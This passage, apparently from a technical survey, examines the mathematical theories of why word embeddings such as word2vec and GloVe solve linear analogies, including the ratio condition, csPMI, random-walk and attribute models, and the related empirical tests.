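This ratio condition must hold for every x in the vocabulary. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) explain in *RAND-WALK* why it is plausible. Both ratios should be near one for words such as "walks" and "food", above one for "he" and "Henry", and below one for "dress", "she" and "Elizabeth". Exact equality is still unlikely, because "Elizabeth" surely favours "queen" over "king" much more strongly than it favours "woman" over "man".

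*On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (Lee, 2015) shows that the squared gap between the PMI vectors is the sum, over all context words, of the squared difference between the logarithms of the two ratios. Every context word at which the ratios differ therefore adds to the gap, and differences at separate words cannot cancel.

The ratio condition also applies to word2vec if the embedding reproduces the shifted PMI table exactly. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) gives a short proof. If the ratios are equal for x, the gap between the target vectors has an inner product of zero with the context vector of x. If this is true for every x and the context vectors span the space, the gap must be zero. The converse is immediate, so the ratio condition is necessary and sufficient in an exact embedding. Pennington and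 colleagues had built GloVe around such ratios without proving this.

### How four words can stand in for the whole vocabulary

Ten numbers can replace 100,000 ratios because target and context vectors are assumed to be equal. If the gap is zero, its inner product with any word's vector is also zero, so the ratio condition holds for that word. The counts among "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" would then guarantee that the ratios match for every word, even an unrelated one such as "carburettor".

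In a real PMI table, a ten-term sum of zero does not guarantee that the analogy closes. When target and context vectors differ, the sum equals the inner product of the target gap and the context gap, which is also zero when the gaps are at right angles. Under the sign-flipped solution, for instance, a target gap of (1, 1) goes with a context gap of (1, −1). Their inner product is zero, although neither parallelogram closes. The sum can even be negative, unlike a squared length. For a real table, the condition on the ten counts is therefore necessary but not sufficient, while the ratio condition is still both.

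When an analogy nearly closes, a further assumption relates the size of the gap between its four embeddings to the size of the mismatch in the ratios. Lee assumes that word vectors spread evenly in all directions, which makes the squared length of any vector proportional to its average squared inner product with the words of the vocabulary. A small gap therefore means a small average mismatch, and vice versa. If the vectors spread unevenly, a mismatch at some context words affects the gap more than an equal mismatch at others.

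### Co-occurrence shifted PMI

Ethayarajh and colleagues define an analogy as an invertible function f on a set of word pairs, with f(x) = y for every pair (x, y). For example, translation from English to French takes "king" to "roi" and "queen" to "reine". In a linear analogy, f adds the same vector to every x, which is the strong form of the claim about relations.

They then look for a statistic that measures the length of the offset, and arrive at the co-occurrence shifted PMI:

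csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) = log [ p(x|y) p(y|x) ]

In the small corpus used earlier, "cup" makes up 4% of the context of "coffee", and "coffee" makes up 2% of the context of "cup". Their csPMI is the logarithm of 0.04 × 0.02, or −7.13. csPMI is never positive, and it is highest when each word makes up a large share of the other's context.

The statistic comes from the squared distance between two vectors, x·x + y·y − 2x·y. With equal target and context vectors and no reconstruction error, this is

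|x − y|² = log p(x|x) + log p(y|y) − csPMI(x, y)

If every word makes up the same share ρ of its own context, the first two terms are constant, and the squared distance is 2 log ρ − csPMI(x, y). Equal offsets have equal lengths, so all the pairs in a linear analogy must have the same csPMI.

The full theorem, in its current version, rests on four assumptions:

- The inner products reproduce the table exactly.
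- The target vectors span the embedding space, and so do the context vectors.
- All words in the analogy have the same ρ, which lies between 0 and 1.
- A uniform stretch combined with a rotation takes every target vector to its context vector, and it reverses no direction. Since the table is symmetric, each context vector must then be the same multiple of its target vector.

Under these assumptions, a set of word pairs shares one offset if and only if three conditions hold. First, the csPMI of x and y is the same for every pair. Second, for any two pairs, csPMI(x₁, x₂) equals csPMI(y₁, y₂). Third, the table rows for the four words in any two pairs lie in one plane.

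The fourth assumption is the least realistic because it excludes the sign-flipped solution that negative eigenvalues require. It also conflicts with Mimno and Thompson's finding that word2vec's context vectors point away from its target vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their conditions idealised and argue that these conditions can explain the pattern without holding exactly.

Applying the distance formula to the whole vocabulary also forces the constant ρ to be unrealistically large. A squared distance cannot be negative, so no two words may predict each other better than a word predicts itself. "Burkina" and "Faso" nearly always occur together. With five context words on each side, each makes up about a tenth of the other's context, so ρ would have to be at least 0.1. Every word would then have to appear, on average, at least once among its own ten neighbours.

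### Equal sides do not make a parallelogram

In response to the 2018 preprint, Allen and Hospedales objected that four points with equal opposite sides need not form a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. If you fold a paper parallelogram along a diagonal, all four sides keep their lengths, but opposite sides are no longer parallel. The current theorem excludes this case by requiring the points to lie in one plane.

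That does not fully repair it, because folding the paper completely flat brings the corners back into one plane. For example, let x₁ = (0, 0), y₁ = (3, 1), x₂ = (1, 1) and y₂ = (4, 0). The distances from x₁ to y₁ and from x₂ to y₂ are both √10, and the distances from x₁ to x₂ and from y₁ to y₂ are both √2. But the offsets y₁ − x₁ = (3, 1) and y₂ − x₂ = (3, −1) differ. The proof therefore shows that the three conditions are necessary, but not that they are sufficient.

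The missing information is in the diagonals. In a parallelogram, the squares of the four sides have the same sum as the squares of the two diagonals. In the folded figure, the squared sides sum to 24 and the squared diagonals to 20, and the difference of 4 is the squared gap. Equality of the two sums is the Gram condition written in distances, and it is enough to make the analogy close exactly, without separate conditions on sides or planes. In terms of csPMI, the sum over the four sides minus the sum over the two diagonals must equal 4 log ρ.

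### Tests of the csPMI theory

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested their theory on 14 categories from Mikolov and colleagues' analogy test, using word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia. If equal csPMI is necessary for a shared offset, analogies should work best in categories where csPMI varies least between word pairs.

| Category | Variance of csPMI | Median co-occurrences per pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
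| Common countries and capitals | 0.35 | 3,436.5 | 95.4% |
| Comparatives | 1.16 | 194.5 | 87.2% |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 1.99 | 46 | 50.0% |
| Family terms | 2.90 | 1,855 | 83.6% |
| Opposites | 3.00 | 49 | 55.4% |
| Countries and currencies | 4.01 | 19 | 9.2% |

Across all 14 categories, the correlation between variance and accuracy was −0.70. Without currencies, it is about −0.57. The frequency of the pairs is a rival explanation for the differences in accuracy. The logarithm of the median number of co-occurrences correlates with accuracy at about 0.75, slightly more strongly than variance does. Rare pairs have noisier csPMI values and less accurate vectors, so rarity could produce both high variance and low accuracy. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the poor result for currencies to the rarity of the pairs.

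They also compared csPMI with the squared distance between the vectors of randomly chosen words. The theory predicts an exact straight line, but the correlation between squared distance and negative csPMI was 0.50, so csPMI accounts for about a quarter of the variation in squared distance. To support the assumption that ρ is constant, they report a correlation of 0.825 between a word's frequency and how often it occurs near itself, excluding words that never occur near themselves.

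### Text as a random walk

Arora and colleagues explain the link between inner products and PMI with a model of how text arises. A "discourse vector" c of length one represents the current topic and drifts slowly through d-dimensional space. At each step, the model produces word w with probability proportional to e^(v_w · c), where v_w is the word's only vector. Words whose vectors point towards the current topic are more likely to appear.

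To find the overall frequency of a word, one averages this probability over all directions of c. In many dimensions, v_w · c follows roughly a bell curve with mean zero and variance |v_w|²/d, and the average of e^X for such a variable X is e raised to half the variance. Two neighbouring words come from almost the same c, so their joint probability depends in the same way on the sum of their vectors:

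log p(w) ≈ |v_w|² / 2d − log Z

log p(w, w′) ≈ |v_w + v_w′|² / 2d − 2 log Z

Subtracting the two single-word terms from the joint term leaves

PMI(w, w′) ≈ v_w · v_w′ / d

Dividing by Z, the sum of e^(v_w · c) over the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities. The derivation works only if Z is nearly the same for every topic. To ensure this, Arora and colleagues assume that word vectors vary in length and point in random directions, spread evenly through the space. Unlike Levy and Goldberg's argument, theirs does not require as many dimensions as words.

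The formula alone does not explain analogies, because its errors are too large. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, the weighted average error in the PMI values was 17%. Solving an analogy involves six inner products, and the best and second-best answers typically differ only slightly, so such errors could easily put the wrong word first.

Arora and colleagues' solution assumes the ratio condition rather than deriving it. For a pair (a, b) in a relation, they suppose that p(x|a)/p(x|b) equals a value that depends only on the relation and x, multiplied by noise. Each context word x then gives one noisy equation for the offset v_a − v_b. With n = 60,000 words and d = 300 dimensions, there are 60,000 equations for 300 unknowns, and least squares averages out most of the noise. They prove that the relative error shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), which is about 0.07 here. This would explain why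 short vectors can solve analogies better than the long rows of the PMI table.

The proof requires that the noise not line up with the main directions of the word vectors, but some of it probably does. Queen is also a rock band, so "guitar", "album" and "concert" would all shift the ratio for "king" and "queen" in the same direction, and averaging over more music words would not remove the error.

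### Do word vectors spread evenly?

Arora and colleagues trained vectors on 3 billion words of Wikipedia and checked their model's assumptions. For 1,000 random directions of c, the sum Z was mostly within 10% of its average. The squared length of a word's vector correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of its frequency, as the model predicts, although the correlation was much weaker for word2vec and GloVe. Their vectors reached 71% accuracy on the large mixed analogy set, compared with 73% for GloVe and 70% for skip-gram.

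They also compared each offset with the main direction of the offsets in its relation. The average cosine was 0.51, so roughly a quarter of a typical offset's squared length lies along the shared direction. They computed the direction from the same offsets, which inflates the figure somewhat. Lee avoided this by testing pairs left out of the computation, and found average cosines between 0.42 and 0.67 across a range of relations and word categories.

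The random-walk model predicts that frequent words have longer vectors, which contradicts the csPMI theory. Under Ethayarajh and colleagues' assumptions, a vector's squared length is proportional to log ρ − log p(w) − log k, so frequent words have shorter vectors. Both theories equate inner products with PMI, apart from scale and the log k shift, but they differ on how often a word occurs near itself.

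Korchinski and colleagues object to the assumption that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. If they were, the PMI table would have d equal eigenvalues. The eigenvalues computed from Wikipedia vary widely, and the strongest eigenvectors correspond to aspects of meaning that also appear in analogies. Korchinski and colleagues find it unlikely that the shape of the space of meanings would be unrelated to the relations between words.

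Mimno and Thompson found that word2vec vectors lie in a narrow cone, which is further evidence that they are not evenly spread. The test with 1,000 random directions would not easily detect the cone, because in hundreds of dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular axis.

These objections are more serious for the derivation of PMI than for the argument about noise, which only requires that no direction be too weak. In Arora and colleagues' vectors, the singular values, which measure the spread along each main axis, had a quadratic mean of 34.3 and a minimum of 11. Eigenvalues correspond to the squares of these numbers, so the average eigenvalue was nearly ten times the smallest. The theorem permits this gap, but the constant in the error is larger as a result.

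### Composition with equal word frequencies

Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram*, start from the original version of skip-gram, in which p(x|i) is proportional to e^(w_i · c_x). They choose paraphrases by the lowest KL divergence, and they assume that the words of a set occur independently of each other given any neighbour x. For "woman" and a further word r, this gives

p(x|woman, r) ∝ p(x|woman) p(x|r) / p(x)

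Multiplying the two exponentials adds the vectors, so the right-hand side is proportional to e^((w_woman + w_r) · c_x) / p(x). If all words are equally frequent, p(x) is a constant, and this is exactly the distribution skip-gram would predict for a word with the vector w_woman + w_r, which makes that sum a perfect paraphrase. If frequencies differ, the paraphrase is the vector whose predicted neighbours have the same average context vector as those of the set. Finding it requires solving a system of non-linear equations.

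For the analogy, Gittens and colleagues suppose that "man" paraphrases {woman, R} and "king" paraphrases {queen, R}, where R is whatever distinguishes "man" from "woman" and "king" from "queen". R need not consist of real words. If words are equally frequent, then man = woman + R and king = queen + R, and eliminating R gives queen = king − man + woman.

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the most common of 100,000 words would be 100,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Gittens and colleagues concede that their assumption of equal frequencies is unrealistic. They note that Mikolov and colleagues found addition more accurate after making the frequencies in the training data more even.

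Allen and Hospedales add that negative sampling does not learn the distribution from which the derivation starts. This difference helps, because at the optimum of negative sampling without the shift, p(x|i) is p(x) multiplied by e^(w_i · c_x). Multiplying two such distributions and dividing by p(x) gives p(x) e^((w_woman + w_r) · c_x), up to a constant, whatever the word frequencies are. The original skip-gram therefore needs the assumption of equal frequencies, but negative sampling, the version most people use, does not. The independence assumption remains, and its failures are the dependence errors in Allen and Hospedales's proof by word transformations.

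### The three accounts compared

| Account | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Exact reconstruction; context vectors a fixed multiple of target vectors; the same ρ for all words in the analogy | Pairs with one offset have equal csPMI | Real PMI tables have negative eigenvalues; the stated conditions also admit folded figures |
| Arora and colleagues | One vector per word; even spread; the ratio condition with unaligned noise | Inner products approximate PMI; fitting many equations reduces noise in offsets | PMI eigenvalues vary widely; word2vec's vectors form a cone |
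| Gittens and colleagues | Original skip-gram; independence given each neighbour; equal word frequencies | The sum of two vectors paraphrases the two words | Frequencies follow Zipf's law; words in a set are often dependent |

All three accounts depend on the ratio condition. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove it equivalent to exact closure, and Arora and colleagues take it as a premise. In Gittens and colleagues' account, if the paraphrases were exact and shared the same R, p(x|man)/p(x|woman) and p(x|king)/p(x|queen) would both be proportional to p(x|R)/p(x), which is the ratio condition up to a constant. None of the three explains why words in a real language should come close to satisfying the condition. Korchinski and colleagues propose that each attribute of a word, such as gender or royalty, affects which words appear near it independently of the word's other attributes, and that this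 is why the condition nearly holds.

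## How word attributes produce shared offsets

In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) derived which part of the statistics word2vec keeps when it has far fewer dimensions than words. Korchinski and colleagues build on this result to explain why the ratio condition nearly holds.

### What word2vec learns first

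Karkada and colleagues simplify word2vec's objective until they can solve it for any number of dimensions. They give each word a single vector. With one fake pair per real pair, words i and j contribute

p(i, j) log σ(x) + p(i)p(j) log σ(−x)

to the objective, where x is their inner product. When x is small, log σ(x) is close to −log 2 + x/2 − x²/8. Substituting this and rearranging gives

constant − ⅛ [p(i, j) + p(i)p(j)] × [x − M(i, j)]²

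M(i, j), the bounded substitute for PMI from an earlier section, is p(i, j) minus p(i)p(j), divided by the average of the two. Training now fits the inner products to M by weighted least squares, with larger weights for frequent words. Karkada and colleagues set all the weights equal, arguing that word2vec achieves something similar by discarding many occurrences of frequent words. The best solution in d dimensions then consists of the d eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

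If the vectors also start out very small and change in tiny steps that reflect the whole corpus, their components along the eigenvectors grow one after another, largest eigenvalue first. For an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the squared size of the component takes a time of about (1/λ) log(λ/v₀) to rise from its starting value v₀ to λ. If v₀ is 0.0001, this is 2.6 units of time for an eigenvalue of 4 and 9.2 units for an eigenvalue of 1. Stopping training early therefore has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions.

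To see how close this is to real training, Karkada and colleagues used 2 billion words of Wikipedia, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200-dimensional embeddings. They compared word2vec with their simplified version and with eigenvectors computed directly from three tables. The analogy score is the share of correct answers on Mikolov and colleagues' test, and the other two scores are rank correlations with human similarity ratings.

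| Vectors | Analogies | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified word2vec | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Eigenvectors of M | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Eigenvectors of positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Eigenvectors of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The eigenvectors of M, which are computed without training, come within two percentage points of word2vec on analogies. Plain PMI does badly because its values fall towards minus infinity for word pairs that almost never co-occur, and least squares uses most of the 200 dimensions to fit those pairs. M avoids this problem because its entries cannot fall below −2.

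Giving each word one vector rules out negative eigenvalues, but this did little harm here because M had 4,795 eigenvalues that were zero or positive, far more than the 200 dimensions could use. On a smaller corpus, Karkada and colleagues introduced the other two simplifications separately. Changing the loss barely altered how the components grew, except late in training, when the original loss lets the vectors keep growing. The equal weights kept the eigenvectors cleanly separated, whereas in ordinary word2vec they mix slightly as they grow.

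The strongest eigenvectors correspond to topics. The words closest to the first are personal names such as "jones" and "david", those closest to the second include "government" and "council", and those closest to the third include "adjacent" and "located". The hundredth has no recognisable theme. The offsets between pairs like "going" and "went" combine a handful of strong eigenvectors, many of them connected with history or change over time, so no single eigenvector represents a relation such as tense. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), a related analysis of next-word prediction, also finds that concepts emerge as the main directions of variation in the training statistics.

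### Words as lists of attributes

Karkada and colleagues' result holds for any text, so it cannot explain why the leading eigenvectors should produce parallelograms. Korchinski and colleagues need an assumption about language to explain that. They borrow from psychology the idea that people characterise a concept by a list of features, and describe each word by m attributes, each either +1 or −1. "Queen" might be +1 for feminine and +1 for royal, and "man" −1 for both. They first assume that every combination of values is a word, so the vocabulary has n = 2^m words. With three attributes, the words sit at the corners of a cube, like the kinship terms in Rumelhart and Abrahamson's illustration.

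The model assumes that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. Let R(i, j) be the ratio p(i, j)/(p(i)p(j)), whose logarithm is the PMI. R is then a product with one factor for each attribute. If both values of an attribute are equally common, its factor is 1 + s when the two words share a value and 1 − s when they differ. The attribute's strength s lies between 0, where the attribute has no effect, and 1, where words with different values never occur together.

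Replacing "king" with "queen" changes only the gender factor, and so does replacing "man" with "woman". For any context word, both replacements therefore change the probability by the same ratio, as the ratio condition requires.

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Write a and b for the values of one attribute in the two words. The logarithm of the factor is

h + g·a·b, with g = ½ log[(1 + s)/(1 − s)] and h = ½ log(1 − s²)

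If the words share a value, a·b is 1 and the expression equals log(1 + s). If they differ, a·b is −1 and it equals log(1 − s). Adding up the attributes gives

PMI(i, j) = constant + g₁a₁b₁ + g₂a₂b₂ + … + g_m a_m b_m

Apart from the constant, this is an inner product. Each word's vector has one coordinate per attribute, equal to +√g or −√g. Changing one attribute changes only its coordinate, by an amount that does not depend on the word's other attributes. All pairs that differ only in gender therefore have exactly the same offset, which is the strong form of the claim about relations.

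The negative constant acts like word2vec's log k shift and cancels in offsets. If one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, as "royal" surely is, the factor also depends on which value the two words share. Its logarithm then gains a separate term for each word, but still contains no products of different attributes. The vectors therefore remain affine in the attributes (each coordinate is a constant plus a weighted sum of the attribute values) and still form parallelograms.

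The PMI table in this model has rank at most m + 1, where m is the number of attributes. Eight attributes give 256 words, but nine dimensions are enough to reproduce their whole table. In this way, short vectors could capture the relations within a large vocabulary.

### Gender and royalty

The smallest case has two attributes and four words. Suppose gender has a strength of 0.5 and royalty a strength of 0.8.

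| Words | Shared attributes | Raw ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| king and king | both | 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 | 0.99 |
| king and queen | royalty | 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 | −0.11 |
| king and man | gender | 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 | −1.20 |
| king and woman | neither | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | −2.30 |

For PMI, g is 0.549 for gender and 1.099 for royalty, so the coordinates are ±0.741 and ±1.048. If we build the vectors from the raw ratios instead, multiplying out the two factors gives

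(1 + 0.5a₁b₁)(1 + 0.8a₂b₂) = 1 + 0.5a₁b₁ + 0.8a₂b₂ + 0.4(a₁a₂)(b₁b₂)

The last term contains the product of each word's two attributes, so the vectors need a third coordinate for it, of size √0.4 = 0.632. Leaving out the constant coordinate, the two sets of vectors are:

| Word | From PMI | From raw ratios |
|---|---|---|
| man | (−0.741, −1.048) | (−0.707, −0.894, 0.632) |
| woman | (0.741, −1.048) | (0.707, −0.894, −0.632) |
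| king | (−0.741, 1.048) | (−0.707, 0.894, −0.632) |
| queen | (0.741, 1.048) | (0.707, 0.894, 0.632) |

When the vectors are fitted to PMI, king − man + woman is (0.741, 1.048), which is exactly the vector of "queen". When they are fitted to raw ratios, it is (0.707, 0.894, −1.897), which differs from "queen" by 2.53 in the third coordinate. "King" is nearer, at a distance of 1.90. Each set of vectors perfectly reproduces the table it was fitted to, so a perfect fit to the co-occurrence data does not guarantee a parallelogram.

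The damage depends on how large the product coordinate is compared with the attribute's own. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study networks that learn two binary concepts, such as the shape and colour of an object. Under a symmetry assumption that the four words here satisfy, they show that the cosine between the two offsets for one concept is

(1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

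where ν is the squared product coordinate divided by the squared coordinate of the concept. For gender, the raw ratios give ν = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and a cosine of only 0.11, so queen − king and woman − man are almost at right angles. For royalty, ν is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.33. The stronger royalty is, the more it distorts the gender offset.

Word2vec approximately learns M rather than the raw ratio or the PMI. For the same four words, M gives a product coordinate of 0.341, a gap of 1.36 and a cosine of 0.55 between the gender offsets, so the parallelogram does not close exactly even though the attributes act independently. Karkada and colleagues show that PMI = M + M³/12 plus even smaller terms, so M nearly equals PMI when associations are weak. If both strengths are 0.2, the cosine between the gender offsets rises to 0.99 with M but only to 0.67 with raw ratios. Word2vec should therefore form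 better parallelograms from many weak attributes than from a few strong ones.

### Accuracy as the dimension grows

The model also predicts the order in which analogies start to work. In the example, the matrix of raw ratios has eigenvalues of 4 for the constant, 3.2 for royalty, 2 for gender and 1.6 for their product. With two dimensions, the vectors contain only the constant and royalty, so "king" and "queen" coincide. Adding gender as a third dimension makes the vectors form a parallelogram, but they no longer form one when the product is added as a fourth.

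With more attributes, a product term can enter the vectors before one of the attributes does. Suppose a third attribute has a strength of 0.3. The product of gender and royalty has a larger eigenvalue, 0.4, so it enters first. Vectors with enough dimensions to express the weak attribute therefore also contain a term that breaks analogies about gender. PMI has no product terms, so extra dimensions do not break these analogies.

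Korchinski and colleagues simulated the model with eight attributes. With PMI, accuracy reached 100% once the vectors had eight dimensions, however strong each attribute was. With raw ratios, accuracy was perfect only when the strengths were almost equal and the dimension was just large enough to include complete groups of eigenvectors, such as all the single attributes or all the products of two. When the strengths varied widely, accuracy with raw ratios usually peaked below 100% and then fell as the dimension increased.

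Korchinski and colleagues' Wikipedia results fit the model. Accuracy levelled off with PMI and was higher than with the raw ratios. Different kinds of analogy began to work at different dimensions, which is consistent with attributes differing in strength. To avoid infinite values, the researchers added 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm, so a pair that never occurs together gets −4.6. The logarithm helps only if something limits the influence of these missing pairs, as plain PMI scored just 8.4% in Karkada and colleagues' comparison.

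Analogy accuracy counts only whether the correct word ranks first, so it can be high even when the parallelograms are inaccurate. Karkada and colleagues found that the offsets within each relation resemble one shared vector plus random noise. As they added dimensions, the shared part at first became clearer, because the vectors gained the few eigenvectors that carry the relation. Later dimensions added mostly noise. The average cosine between the predicted point and the correct word fell sharply, yet accuracy often stayed high because all the words move apart in a larger space, leaving fewer other words near the predicted point.

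Torii, Maeda and Hidaka (2024), in *Distributional hypothesis as isomorphism between word-word co-occurrence and analogical parallelograms*, also argue that the parallelograms are in the data. They counted word pairs in 2.9 billion words of Wikipedia and decomposed the table of counts into vectors that could solve analogies without any word2vec training. They also trained word2vec without negative sampling, which adds fake word pairs, and concluded that negative sampling is sufficient for analogies but not necessary. They then wrote a small artificial corpus whose word vectors form a parallelepiped, a box with eight corners and parallel opposite faces. Three independent binary attributes would produce the same figure. In the attribute model, even the logarithms of plain counts would be enough, because a word's frequency is also a product of one factor per attribute.

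### Noise and missing words

Real co-occurrence counts will not follow the model exactly, so Korchinski and colleagues added independent random noise to every entry of the PMI table. An attribute affects all the entries at once, so its eigenvalue grows in proportion to the vocabulary size n. Noise in separate entries largely cancels, so its largest eigenvalue grows only as 2σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The attributes therefore stand out more clearly as the vocabulary grows. With eight attributes of strength 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, each attribute has an eigenvalue of about 141, while the noise reaches about 32. With twelve such attributes, each has an eigenvalue of about 2,250, while the noise reaches about 128.

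In the simulations, PMI vectors still solved analogies very well at this level of noise, provided the dimension was not too high. Each dimension beyond the number of attributes adds an eigenvector made of noise, and accuracy collapsed at a dimension of roughly √n/σ. This is a practical reason to keep vectors short, besides saving computation. But the calculation depends on errors being independent from one entry to the next, and the errors caused by the rock band Queen are not independent.

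Another problem is that most combinations of attributes, such as a royal carburettor, have no common word. Korchinski and colleagues tested the effect of this by simulating twelve attributes, which give 4,096 possible words, and keeping a random 15% of the words. This deletes more than 97% of the table of word pairs, since an entry remains only if both its words do. Even with moderate noise added, analogies still worked very well once the vectors had twelve dimensions. The eigenvalues of the attributes shrank in proportion to the vocabulary and otherwise hardly changed, as long as there were many more words than attributes.

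Some combinations of attributes are systematically missing from a real vocabulary. Royalty, for example, applies to people but hardly ever to machine parts. These gaps make attributes correlated, so an eigenvector may combine several of them. Correlation alone would not remove the parallelograms. If the remaining entries keep their values, the PMI of any two remaining words is still the same sum over attributes, so every eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is still affine in the attributes. Whether the gaps are random matters for a narrower result, that each attribute gets its own eigenvector. Karkada and colleagues found topics among the leading eigenvectors, which suggests that eigenvectors mix attributes in real data.

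Korchinski and colleagues also allow an attribute to have a neutral value, for words like "carburettor" that are neither masculine nor feminine. Each attribute then needs two coordinates, one contrasting masculine with feminine words and one contrasting neutral with gendered words. When few words are gendered, the masculine–feminine contrast keeps nearly the same eigenvalue.

### Removing the sentences that pair the words

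If shared offsets come from attributes that affect the whole vocabulary, the offsets should not depend on sentences that mention the related words together. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) tested this in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*. For each relation, they deleted every sentence containing a related pair, such as Lisbon and Portugal, and trained new vectors on the rest. In a stricter version, they deleted every sentence containing any two words from the relation's whole list, such as Lisbon and Spain.

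The main corpus was UMBC, which contains 3 billion words from the web. They used 80% of it as the starting text and trained 300-dimensional vectors with CBOW, a variant of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours. The table gives the accuracy for the six semantic relations from Mikolov and colleagues' test.

| Relation | Full text | Related pairs deleted | Any two listed words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
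| Common capitals | 61.7% | 53.0% | 51.4% |
| All capitals | 49.4% | 31.3% | 30.1% |
| Currencies | 8.7% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| US cities and states | 14.1% | 7.7% | 8.6% |
| Family terms | 91.1% | 85.0% | 69.8% |
| Nationalities | 86.4% | 80.2% | 81.3% |
| Average | 51.9% | 43.7% | 41.2% |

Deleting sentences also makes the words rarer, so as a control, Chiang and colleagues replaced each deleted sentence with two others, each containing one of the two words. The average was then 43.9%, almost the same as without replacement, so lower word frequency explains little of the loss. On Wikipedia, the average fell from 59.0% to 52.0% when they deleted the related pairs.

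Chiang and colleagues call the effect marginal, but that description fits nationalities better than capitals, where the number of correct answers on the full list fell by more than a third. One of the errors suggests why. For the word that is to Spain as Canberra is to Australia, Barcelona ranked first, Valencia second and Madrid fifth. Many sentences provide evidence that Madrid is a large Spanish city, but evidence that it is the capital probably depends more on sentences that mention both Madrid and Spain.

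For some relations, the direct pairings even seem to reduce accuracy. After the harsher deletion on Wikipedia, accuracy for opposites such as "before" and "after" rose from 29.4% to 44.6%. The deletion affected over 21 million sentences, about a fifth of the corpus, so it may have changed more than the pairings.

Korchinski and colleagues explain the general robustness by counting entries. With eight attributes, the PMI table has 65,536 entries. Each word has one partner that differs from it only in gender, so removing all these pairs changes only 256 entries, one in each row. If every attribute has a strength of 0.5, the PMI of such a pair is about 2.1. Setting these entries to zero shifts each eigenvalue by at most that amount, while the eigenvalue for gender is about 141. "Queen" gets its gender coordinate from its associations with all the masculine and feminine words in the vocabulary,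 not just with "king".

Korchinski and colleagues also removed the entries for related pairs from the Wikipedia table, and accuracy fell only slightly. In 2026, Karkada and colleagues reported that the arrangement of month names likewise survived the removal of all sentences that mention two months. These results are good evidence that relations depend on many words at once. They do not show that the attributes act independently, since any pattern that extends over the whole vocabulary would survive the loss of a few entries.

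### Ambiguous, interacting and hierarchical attributes

The model gives each word one list of attributes, which does not suit words with several senses. Suppose "bank" refers equally often to a lender and a riverside, and that some context word occurs with the first sense ten times as often as chance predicts and with the second a tenth as often. The ratio for "bank" is the average of the two, 5.05, so its PMI is 1.62, whereas the average of the two senses' PMI values is zero. The PMI of "bank" is closer to that of the sense with the stronger association, so the word's vector is not the midpoint between its senses, and in general no single list of attributes would produce it. Korchinski and colleagues mention such words as a limitation.

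Attributes can also interact, as in the earlier example of "Elizabeth", where the effect of gender depends on royalty. This interaction adds a product term to the PMI itself, which the logarithm no longer removes. Yang and colleagues' formula gives a cosine of 0.82 between the two gender offsets when the squared product coordinate is a tenth of the squared gender coordinate. That may be high enough to solve an analogy, but the cosine falls to zero when the two squared coordinates are equal.

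Interactions of this kind are likely to be common. Yang and colleagues prove that offsets in a simplified network become exactly parallel by the end of training if the product term is absent from either the inputs or the target outputs. Otherwise the cosine between the offsets stays below one. When they trained a larger network on images of coloured shapes, the cosine levelled off well below one.

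The main weakness of the attribute model as an explanation is that Korchinski and colleagues assume the attributes are independent, and the ratio condition holds because of that assumption. They do not list the attributes of real words and check whether their effects multiply. The evidence for the model is indirect. It correctly predicts the benefit of the logarithm, the rise in accuracy at low dimensions and the robustness to missing pairs, none of which follows from the ratio condition alone. The model also makes the condition easier to believe, because a few dozen roughly independent attributes are a simpler assumption than 100,000 separate coincidences between ratios.

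Some attributes apply only within a category. The difference between birds and fish, for example, has no counterpart among plants. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the approach to hierarchies of categories. They use WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, such as "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". They assume that the co-occurrence of two words, corrected for frequency, depends only on the number of links between them, and they find that average values of M fall roughly exponentially as that number grows.

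From this they prove that the leading eigenvectors divide a regular hierarchy from the top down. In a small tree of organisms, one eigenvector separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart sampled many 15-word trees from WordNet and compared the predicted eigenvectors with those of embeddings built from M. The match was consistently better than with shuffled words. They left out ambiguous words, so the problem of ambiguity remains open.

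A hierarchy of this kind does not produce a shared offset for the relation between a category and its members. For the organisms, Nava and Wyart fitted the inner products with 1.967 × e^(−1.235t), where t is the number of links between two words. Under this formula, the offsets from "animal" to "bird" and from "animal" to "fish" have a cosine of 0.35. The offsets from "animal" to "bird" and from "plant" to "flower" are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.03, although both lead from a category to one of its members.

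## Relations that need a projection or a matrix as well as an offset

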